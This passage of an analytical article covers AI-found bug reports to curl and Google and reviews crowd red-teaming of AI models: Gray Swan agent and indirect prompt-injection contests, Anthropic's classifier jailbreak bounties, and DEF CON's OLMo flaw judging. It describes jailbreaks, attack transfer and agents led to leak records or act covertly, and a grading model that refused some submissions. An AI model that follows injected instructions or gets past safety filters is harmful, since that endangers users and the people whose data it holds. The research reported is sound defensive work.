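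Part of the difference between Google and curl may come from what each counts as a valid report. In March, Google complained of two kinds of bad report (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a vulnerability. Others identified real coding errors, but in code that the program never runs or where the error hardly affects security. Stenberg would call the second kind "just a bug", and such reports made up about 43% of those curl received in 2026. Only about 15% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, so the rest would also be invalid under a programme that pays only for vulnerabilities.

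Payment may also matter. Google's reward page still listed up to $7,500 for a vulnerability of the kind it stopped accepting, while curl paid nothing. Someone with an automated tool loses little by sending fifty doubtful reports if one might earn that much. Google could test this explanation because it ended rewards for some projects in April and kept them for others. If reports fell only for the projects that lost rewards, that would be better evidence about payment than anything from curl, but Google hasn't published such figures.

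The two also differ in who checks the reports. Seven people who know curl well assess reports about that one program, whereas Google's programme covered many projects. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that the submissions overwhelmed both Google's engineers and the maintainers of the individual projects. Google also has to deal with AI-found vulnerabilities of its own. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says discoveries from inside and outside Google have completely overwhelmed the company.

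The difference in counting probably explains a good deal, since Google itself cited real but unimportant errors as an example of the problem. It can't account for the invented explanations, but Google described those in March, when slop reports to curl were only just ending, and the October announcement doesn't say whether they were still common.

### What a confirmed report costs

A simple calculation shows why the confirmation rate matters so much to reviewers. Suppose *N* reports arrive and a share *p* of them is valid. Each valid report takes *T* hours to confirm and fix, and each invalid one takes *t* hours to dismiss. The reviewers spend *NpT* hours on the valid reports and *N*(1 − *p*)*t* hours on the invalid ones. Dividing the total by the number of valid reports, *Np*, gives the cost of each:

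*T* + *t*(1 − *p*)/*p*

At a confirmation rate of *p*, reviewers must read (1 − *p*)/*p* invalid reports for every valid one, which is a little under six at 15% and 19 at 5%. If they spend ten hours on a valid report and two on an invalid one, they spend about 21 hours per confirmed vulnerability at the 15% rate and 48 at the 5% rate. At the 5% rate, they spend 38 of those 48 hours on invalid reports.

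The ten and two hours are assumptions, and two may be too low. Stenberg estimated that in 2025 each report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of the team's time. If dismissing a report takes six hours, the totals rise to 44 and 124 hours. A convincing false report therefore does more damage than a clumsy one, because it takes longer to dismiss. The buffer overflow report of 2023 was an early sign of this.

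By this measure, curl's position improved a great deal in 2026, since each confirmed vulnerability took less than half as much work as before. But the measure doesn't account for how many reports arrive. The total work for *N* reports is *N*(*pT* + (1 − *p*)*t*), and because a valid report takes longer than an invalid one, the average report takes more work as the confirmation rate rises. With the same assumed hours, the average report takes 2.4 hours at a confirmation rate of 5% and 3.2 hours at 15%, so the number of reports would have to fall by a quarter to keep the total work steady.

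Instead, the number of reports rose. In September 2025 the project received about 3.5 a week, which would mean roughly 8 hours of work if 5% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. In April 2026 it received 8.4 a week, which would mean 27 hours if 15% were confirmed. The maintainers would be confirming about seven times as many vulnerabilities for about three times the work, which is worthwhile if they have the hours. At ten reports a day and the same 15% rate, a week's reports would take 224 hours, or more than five people working full time.

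Ordinary bugs add to the load because the formula treats every finding that isn't a vulnerability as something to dismiss, which leaves out the time needed to fix them. It gives 130 hours for the 45 findings from OSS Scanner, or 26 per confirmed vulnerability. If each of the 36 ordinary bugs takes four hours to understand and fix, the total rises to 202 hours. The extra hours improve curl, but Stenberg points out that no user had ever run into most of these problems.

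Curl's maintainers can't ignore the trivial vulnerabilities. If they refuse to list a real one in the CVE catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). They can only be stricter about what they call a vulnerability, or postpone the work. In the first week of December, Anthropic sent another 25 findings, all graded low severity. The team already had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to announce with the release planned for December 9, and left the new batch until afterwards (*Daniel's week*, December 5, 2026).

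## What have crowds found when they tested AI models?

The organiser of a public red-teaming exercise chooses the models, defines success and sets a closing date, whereas people who report bugs in curl decide for themselves what to look at. The organiser can also record every failed attempt. Bug bounties usually have no such record, because hunters submit only the bugs they think they have found.

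In 2023, visitors to DEF CON tried to make AI models misbehave in the Generative AI Red Team challenge, and entrants in the online contest HackAPrompt tried to make models ignore their instructions. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, say that such contests proved effective at finding vulnerabilities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a more sceptical analysis of the DEF CON event, which concluded that red-teaming can't properly assess the harms that arise in everyday use. The larger exercises that followed were consistent with both judgements.

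### Exercises open to the public

In September and October 2024, NIST ran a pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised the public red-teaming, which Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Any adult living in the US could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Because spoilers are harmless, the last task lets strangers test whether a model keeps to a rule without producing anything dangerous.

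Humane Intelligence then picked a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers. In late October, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, the team attacked office software from four developers. They also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide to testing. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. Their paper supports the second claim better than the first, because it explains how the exercises worked but not how many failures people found or what the developers then fixed.

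### Contests to break AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools to act, for example by sending an email or placing an order. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest to make agents break their own rules. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The organisers built 44 simulated scenarios and ran them on 22 models. In one scenario, contestants had to get a clerk agent with the medical records of 100 patients to hand over another person's records. In another, they had to get an agent that sold insulin to charge ten times the legal maximum.

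Nearly 2,000 contestants, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to break the models. More than 62,000 succeeded, including at least one for every target behaviour on every model. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals.

Zou and colleagues then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, and ran it on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, models committed violations on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models did so on nearly all of them. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the benchmark private and update it from later contests, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it.

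Gray Swan's next large contest, in late 2025, focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

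Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the UK and US institutes received all the attacks. Gray Swan published 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. How the developers used the data is less clear. In a selected set of the contest's attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released later, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that improvement may have had nothing to do with the contest.

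The contest has since become regular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its platform on October 20 with its largest contest yet, offering $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The targets this time included the kind of agent software that companies deploy, and new scenarios appeared each week until November 2.

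### Anthropic's test of its filters

Anthropic used a crowd to test constitutional classifiers, a pair of filters that block questions and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It first ran an invitation-only bounty, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions (summarised in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Over two months, 183 active participants failed to find one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The range is wide because the estimate relies partly on participants' memories.

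That prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic built a less restrictive version and, from February 3 to 10, 2025, invited the public to try to get past its defenses on eight questions. People spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody succeeded on all eight. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

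Anthropic said it would use the findings in later versions. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a filter redesigned because further testing had exposed weaknesses in the old one. Outside testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and found two in 226,000 queries to the new one. Anthropic reports this as less than half the rate. But at the old rate, testers would have found only about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for a version of the new design that uses less compute, in which testers found five weaknesses when about eleven would be expected at the old rate. However, those testers had different questions and bounty terms.

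### What the results can establish

A contest can prove that a failure exists if someone can reproduce it. Dziemian and colleagues could judge each attack only once. When they reran a selection of the successful attacks on the same models, many didn't work a second time, so the 8,648 successes include some that happened by chance.

Contests also give an idea of how much effort it takes to find a failure. Anthropic's public test lasted five days before anyone got through, and Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. But these results depend on who takes part, and a better-equipped attacker may succeed where a crowd finds nothing. Nobody in Anthropic's later bounty found a universal jailbreak for the lower-compute version of the new filter, but expert red-teamers working outside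 the bounty did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The contests' best evidence is on transfer, meaning whether an attack that works on one model also works on another. Dziemian and colleagues tested 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break in their contest, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern, and also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. An attack that breaks a well-defended model is therefore a warning to other developers too, while one that breaks a weak model may concern only that model's users.

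Contest results can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Even the success rate within a contest depends heavily on what the organisers divide by. The third row of the table below comes from Crucible, a practice site run by the company Dreadnode. Mulla and colleagues studied 214,271 attempts there by 1,674 people on 30 challenges.

| Contest or site | Share of single attempts that succeeded | Share by a larger unit |
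|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | 3.4% | 12.7% of sessions |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 3.2% | 12.8% of attacks that people submitted for judging |
| Crucible, 2024–25 | 2.0% | 48.8% of pairings of a user with a challenge |

Someone could truthfully report either 2% or 49% as the success rate of attacks on Crucible. The pharmacy can't use either figure to estimate how many of its customers will get a dangerous answer, since most customers aren't attacking the chatbot.

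Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real deployments. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. The organisers had also asked some companies to switch off their extra filters. For these reasons, the researchers call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack. That seems too reassuring, because the rates average over everyone's failed experiments, whereas a real attacker can reuse an attack that already works. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks, 53% worked against the most vulnerable model.

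Comparing success rates between two versions of a system can be just as misleading. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a contest with more than 500 participants in which people attacked the same task with and without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded against a filter called PromptGuard. The filter probably didn't make attacks easier. It is more likely that different people tried the two versions, or that they had learned what worked by the time they reached the second.

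Finding out how often an AI system does harm requires watching people use it normally. NIST included this kind of field testing in ARIA alongside red-teaming. According to NIST's design document, field testing can reveal whether, how often and for whom an interaction has a good or bad effect. NIST (2025) presents the combination of field testing and red-teaming as the pilot's main contribution to AI evaluation.

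### How prizes and scoring steer the crowd

Contestants do what earns points. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a successful attack scored 5,000 minus its length in tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. To keep people innovating, the organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one. But the rule also gave contestants good reason to keep cutting words from attacks that already worked, and developers learn little from that.

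Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest rewarded speed, being first and the total number of successes. Rewarding volume encourages repetition. In the late 2025 contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, whereas finds in a typical bug bounty programme decline within weeks. This is probably because a bounty programme pays once for each bug, which the company then fixes, while Gray Swan removed only attacks with identical text, so a slightly reworded attack counted as new. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in each of four families, a single person had written every example. The 8,648 successes therefore likely represent far fewer distinct weaknesses.

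Anthropic's bounty paid only for a universal jailbreak. This disappointed Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. A participant whose method got seven answers out of ten had little reason to report it. Anthropic's later tests partly addressed this objection by counting any attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

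The grader matters too, because contestants adjust their attacks to its verdicts. Anthropic's automated grader, itself a language model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Most affected contestants submitted again, and Anthropic calculates that only 0.26% of outcomes would have changed without these refusals. A larger difference from real life is that contestants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough to be dangerous, while a real wrongdoer would have to try the instructions to find out.

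Some contests are built to test the players. HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that trains security professionals, ran a ten-day contest with 11 increasingly difficult challenges. Bozdemir and Bertollo, in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, report that 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98% of the active players finished the introductory challenge and 34% finished the last one. Roughly a third solved everything, and many solved very little. Because the organisers set the challenges, these figures are better evidence of the range of skill among the players than of any product's security.

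They also show why it matters how organisers count participants, since more than half of those who registered never played. Anthropic's count of 339 people in its public test is apparently too low, because it equals the number who passed the first question and so leaves out everyone who tried it and failed.

### What people add when machines do the testing

Crucible's users could type their attacks into a web page or send them from a program. Mulla and colleagues compared the two methods across every pairing of a user with a challenge. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the pairings where they used a program at any point, and in 47.6% of those where they only typed. Only 347 pairings, about 5%, involved a program. The success rate with programs was higher on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the difference wasn't only due to people using programs on easier challenges, although on many challenges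 only a handful of people used one.

Still, the comparison is weaker evidence for automation than it seems. People who automate their attempts are probably more skilled and determined than average, and might have done better by hand as well. Mulla and colleagues also treated any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, and they acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some manual sessions. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions, so much of the advantage may come from trying more often.

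People also ran these programs, and in 187 of the 347 pairings the user switched between running a program and typing by hand. Successful solutions typed by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, partly because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with a machine more directly. Their search program used a language model to propose attacks, examined the results and tried again, up to 800 times per scenario. It succeeded on 69% of 29 scenarios, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on all of them. But this compares a crowd with a single run of the program. Three people each tried all 29 scenarios alone. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. On this evidence, the program was about as good as a strong individual,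 and the crowd's perfect score came from the number and variety of contestants. The researchers expected several runs of the program to narrow the gap.

Later tools need less human direction. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges on which models working alone solved up to 61%. On the hard challenges, they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people. Those were 2025 models, and agents have become much more capable since, so we can't justify using human testers on the grounds that people are better at getting past a known safeguard.

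People may still be needed to decide what is worth attacking. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* proposes that an agent run the attacks while a person sets the strategy. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* compares the instructions organisers have given to people and to agents, and arrives at a similar division of work. People can use judgement to turn a description of a situation into a plan of attack, though organisers mostly give them simple interfaces and targets. Agents need detailed instructions about how to attack but can work with any interface. For example, a pharmacist might wonder whether a chatbot knows that two common medicines are dangerous together, and an agent could then ask about that pair in a thousand ways.

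This division depends on having people who understand the work. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers, and warns that careless automation could limit the growth of their expertise. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack the leading models has already shrunk, because attacking an agent takes far more technical preparation than fooling a chatbot. The company's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but only because Gray Swan works to keep them interested. The relaunched platform has permanent challenges for beginners and a route into paid testing. Its rules also require a person to drive each agent under test, and bar anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

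### Languages, cultures and subject knowledge

Singapore's exercises are the best argument for a varied crowd. In late 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence tested four language models for cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an event on November 5 with 54 experts from nine Asian countries who worked in fields such as culture and language. Over 300 people from seven countries also took part online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*.

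The trade magazine Campaign Asia reports that 86.1% of the biased answers took only one prompt, so testers mostly didn't need elaborate tactics. Nearly 70% of the biased answers were in regional languages. That suggests weaker protection outside English, but the figure would also be high if people did most of their testing in those languages. The number of attempts in each language would show whether protection is actually weaker.

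IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that participants contributed their knowledge before testing began, in workshops where they helped to list the three main concerns about bias in each country. The summary also recommends consulting people in each country about where to set the threshold for a harmful answer. An AI agent can write any number of questions in Thai or Vietnamese, but it can't settle what people in Thailand or Vietnam find insulting. A more rigorous test of whether local testers are needed would be to give an agent the same brief and have local judges mark its findings alongside those of the human testers.

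IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data. IMDA's Darshini Ramiah said afterwards, in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that guardrails that seem robust in English can fail when users switch to another language, script or local slang, so language matters for ordinary security as well as bias. A filter at the pharmacy could block a request in English but miss the same request in Khmer.

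There is less evidence on whether subject knowledge helps. Humane Intelligence invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers to the ARIA pilot as well as engineers, but Kennedy and colleagues don't break down the results by profession. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who, by Fredrikson's account, just happened to be good at tricking models. Organisers couldn't have picked this person out by job title, which is a good reason to let anyone enter, but the example doesn't show that knowing the law helped.

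## How should a report about a model's flaw be judged?

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). To win the full bounty, they had to convince a panel that Ai2 should change what it told users about the model. Just getting a bad answer from the model earned them little. They submitted 200 reports in two days, and the panel paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

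The panel's members came from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing nonprofit. They acted as a company that receives reports from the public. McGregor and colleagues, several of whom sat on the panel, later described the difficulties it had in unusual detail.

### Criteria and stages of review

AI Village's *Rubric* set out three criteria. For significance, the judges decided whether the report showed a violation of the model card. For consistency, they checked whether Ai2's published tests already covered the behaviour. For evidence, they looked at how the participant had chosen the prompts, what the participant had done to them and how many there were. The ideal report gave adequate evidence of a violation in an area that no published test covered.

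A report that contradicted an existing test had to meet a higher standard of proof. For example, the model card cited a test in which OLMo mostly refused to help write malware, so the judges would closely examine the data behind any report that it readily helped. This seems right, because the earlier test is evidence too.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. They couldn't do 200 of those in a weekend, so they checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. The judges returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant, most often because the participant had shown one example of a failure the panel already knew about. They used stock replies at this stage and wrote more individual ones later. Participants could revise and resubmit their reports. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village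 also promised that independent experts would mediate disputes.

Reviewing in stages reduces the time it takes to dismiss a bad report, which was the main burden at curl. It helps less with reports that look good. In several submissions, the argument didn't match the attached data, and the judges found this out only by checking samples. Even with the quick checks, the judges worked nonstop all weekend, according to CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research centre whose staff attended.

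### Why one bad answer proves little

A tester needs only about 100 attempts, on average, to see a failure in a system that behaves properly 99% of the time, as AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out. The failure is real, but the developer learns nothing new from it if they already report a 1% failure rate. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) adds that a leading model with a 99% refusal rate would still produce billions of toxic answers. If each one counted as a separate vulnerability, the developer might have to disclose them all, even if they had the same cause.

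This reasoning applies only to claims about rates. If the developer of the pharmacy's chatbot claims that it never shows one customer another customer's prescriptions, a single reproducible case disproves the claim.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who took part and wrote about it for CSET, quotes a claim about a rate from OLMo's model card. It said that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose a tester asks 60 such questions and the model answers eight that it should have refused. At a 5% failure rate, the tester would expect three. The chance of exactly *k* failures is

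C(60, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(60 − *k*)

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* questions out of 60. Adding this up for every *k* from zero to seven gives 99%, so eight or more failures would happen only about 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were below 5%, they would be rarer still. The tester has good evidence that the claim is wrong, although not of how wrong it is, since the result fits failure rates from about 7% to 24%. By contrast, a tester who asks 60 questions will see at least one failure 95% of the time even if the model fails on exactly 5% of them.

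The calculation assumes that the 60 questions are a fair sample of the class, so it is invalid if the tester chose them after seeing the answers. At a 5% failure rate, someone who asks 160 questions should expect eight failures, and can report them as eight out of 60 by leaving out 100 refusals. An honest tester can make a similar mistake by choosing the class after seeing the results. If a tester asks 60 questions in each of 20 classes and the claim holds in all of them, there is about an 18% chance that at least one class will show eight or more failures. If all 495 participants had each run one 60-question test, about five would have found eight or more failures by luck.

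Reporters can avoid selective reporting by declaring the class of questions first, choosing the questions before seeing any answers, and counting every attempt. At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. But a log doesn't show whether the questions represent the class, and because OLMo is an open model, anyone could have tried questions on their own computer beforehand. A judge who doubts a report can test the model on new questions from the declared class. If the model really fails on 13% of such questions, it will probably fail at about the same rate on the new ones.

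A log also shows how many times the tester tried each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries per request and the other got one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

### Small awards and two winners

After half a day of judging, the panel raised the bounty from $50 to $500 for showing that the model card needed a change, and offered $50 for a single prompt that made the model violate the card. It then went back over all the reports so far and paid more than 20 of the $50 awards.

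Most of these were for jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce. Ten slightly different jailbreaks would have earned as much as one systematic flaw, for much less work. The panel therefore stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of the first day, though a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it came with evidence of a more general failure. Given the total paid, the panel can have made about a dozen $500 awards at most, so few of the 200 reports can have met the higher standard.

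McGregor and colleagues still recommend some reward for single examples, with limits, because it gives people a sense of progress. Their main evidence is the experience of Dustin Farley, a security engineer, which he describes in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. Farley had mostly used AI for creative projects and had to ask the panel what a model card was. His first report was returned with a request to quote the claim he disputed and compare its failure rate with the one he found. By that evening he had four $50 awards.

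The ban on $50 jailbreaks frustrated Farley, but he stayed up until three in the morning running 20 prompts 25 times each. The panel asked for more data, and after another round of revisions he won his first $500. He won $2,350 in all, from two $500 awards, seven $50 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. He found that one way of altering prompts cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%, and the panel added those figures to the model card. McGregor and colleagues say he wouldn't have persisted without the $50 awards, which is plausible, but nobody can check it.

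The panel had good reason to want more prompts from Farley, because repeating a prompt adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of questions and never on the rest. A tester who runs 20 questions 25 times each might record 50 failures in 500 outputs. That would be almost impossible in 500 independent trials with a 5% failure rate. But the 50 failures come from two questions, and about 26% of random samples of 20 questions would include two or more that the model always fails.

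Shea-Blymyer, a policy researcher whom McGregor and colleagues also profile, began with a jailbreak too. After asking an organiser what counted as a flaw, Shea-Blymyer decided to attack the model card instead of the model. The card didn't say whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer first got OLMo to agree with common mistakes about the law, but this meant reading every answer closely. Shea-Blymyer then asked about laws that didn't exist. Any summary of them had to be invented, so even a non-lawyer could easily judge the answers.

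Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts, and the panel replied that the report was promising but needed 20. After Shea-Blymyer added 12 more, the report won the prize for the best single submission. The panel changed OLMo's model card to say that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

Both winners had a lot of help. Farley took questions to the judges' table, ran into a judge in the evening, and was walked through the testing software by someone from the UK's AI Safety Institute. On the last day he earned $50 for an unclear report after explaining it in person. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this kind of contact, and AI Village described its main aim as teaching people how professionals evaluate models. The exercise shows that some beginners can learn to write a good report in a weekend with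 experts in the room. It doesn't show how many would manage with only written instructions, or whether a panel could handle thousands of reports from strangers. There is also no similar account of people who gave up after their reports were returned.

When AI Village announced the 2025 event, it wrote that its own crowds had produced findings in formats that were difficult for vendors to use at scale. It made that event a hackathon for building better tests.

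### What the model card promises

A reporter can't show that a model violates its developer's intent unless the developer has stated that intent. McGregor, Anoke and Judd complain that model cards usually list test scores without saying what the model is for. For the exercise, Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes wrote a new card that presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses and its filter, WildGuard, as a way to prohibit harmful ones. They made the claims too ambitious and left out many details to give participants plenty to attack.

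This makes some of the findings less impressive. Other Ai2 documents, which the participants didn't have, already ruled out legal advice, so the winning report mainly filled a gap in a card written for the event. The correction would still have helped anyone who read only the card, but nobody had to change the model.

When reports are judged against the card, a developer can also reduce the number of flaws that count by promising less. McGregor and colleagues discuss two ways to write a card and favour combining them. A denylist permits every use except those the developer has found unsafe, while an allowlist permits only the uses it names, ideally with evidence that each one is safe. An allowlist discourages vagueness, because a developer that promises little also permits customers few uses.

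*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy. This covers harmful behaviour that the developer never thought to mention, but the reporter and the developer may disagree about what the implicit policy was.

An average can also hide a weaker result for one group. Shea-Blymyer asks whether the model card should change if a model refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people. The lower figure doesn't contradict the average, so strictly it isn't a violation, but left-handed users would presumably still want to know. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* encouraged people to look for such groups, including those that existing tests don't cover, such as the Māori. A judge can add the group's figure to the card without declaring the average false.

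The filter's unexpectedly permissive setting also made it hard for the panel to tell which part of the system had failed. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, rather than replacing the answer with a fixed refusal. OLMo sometimes didn't follow the instruction, and the participants couldn't see the setting. Many reports therefore described a failure of this combination of model and filter. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the card should state how well the whole system performs.

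### Who decides what is harmful

Judges must decide which answers are failures before anyone can count them. The panel often had to make judgement calls, because an answer could be harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted it, and some material that is taboo in one culture is acceptable in another. The judges could consult legal experts, and they looked up whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. They struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day they required submissions in English. That made their work manageable but excluded the languages in which Singapore's exercises had found many biased answers.

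McGregor and colleagues think they coped partly because hackers tend to send similar reports. They advise a developer that can't judge reports about some use, such as medicine, to disclaim that use and train the model to refuse it. This would be a serious loss for a small developer, which might have to give up many harmless uses. It could lose less by hiring a pharmacist for a few hours a month to judge medical reports.

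Many researchers now have AI models grade the answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 responses from two models. The share of responses graded as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. A human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One grader rated the first model as more vulnerable, another the second, and the other six found hardly any difference.

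The graders all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, mostly because the model had clearly failed to do anything harmful. But the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the annotator counted as successful attacks. Part of the disagreement arose, according to Wan and colleagues, because some graders check whether the model did what the user asked and others check whether the answer could do harm. An obviously absurd story written in reply to a request for fake news might do what the user asked but be too implausible to do harm. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to state which of the two they are measuring and to check the grader against a small sample that people have labelled.

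A grader's mistakes can undermine the statistical argument. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the failure rate that a grader will report on average:

*sa* + *f*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true failure rate, *s* is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures. Suppose the model fails on 5% of questions and the grader has an *s* of 90% and an *f* of 5%. The measured failure rate will be 9.25%, nearly twice the true one, because most answers are acceptable and even a small *f* produces many false alarms. Eight or more failures in 60 would then occur about 19% of the time instead of 1%, even though the model's claimed failure rate was correct.

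Some graders miss failures. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested eight graders that sorted answers into four classes, and found that some small models never or almost never recognised when a model had complied with a harmful request. One of them labelled none of 900 responses as compliance, yet it agreed with a reference grader on 78% of them. Anyone can detect this problem by counting how often the grader uses each label.

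Repeating the grading can also help find doubtful verdicts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards? (2026)*, a grader judged each response five times, and a person then labelled a sample of 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person and the grader agreed on 79% of the responses where the grader had been unanimous, but on only 56% where it had been divided, which was no better than chance. A developer could have people review the divided cases, but that would miss the unanimous verdicts that were wrong, which this person's labels put at about one in five.

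Both human checks in these studies relied on a single annotator. Wan and colleagues used graders such as GPT-4o, and the worst results in Bin Safi's study came from models small enough to run on one computer, so current models may make far fewer outright errors. The developer would still have to settle the disagreement over which question to ask.

At DEF CON, automated scoring confused participants more than it helped. McGregor and colleagues most wish they had given participants a way to label each output themselves, for example as safe or unsafe. Judges could then have checked a sample of the labels instead of reading everything.

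### Repeating and combining reports

To repeat a failure, a reviewer needs to know exactly which system produced it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user had reached the model through a website, another product or a programming interface. The forms had between seven and 53 questions, but most asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Longpre and colleagues built a form with up to about 30 fields, six of them required, that shows people only the questions that apply to them. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster triage.

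Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that careful preparation helps bug reports get accepted. *Copilot or Culprit? (2026)* describes 53 reports of bugs that an AI-assisted process had found. Each report followed a template with the version tested, the commands to run and a reproducer. The submitters reran every reproducer on the latest version and had colleagues review each report before sending it. Maintainers accepted 37 of the 39 reports they had ruled on, but there was no comparison group.

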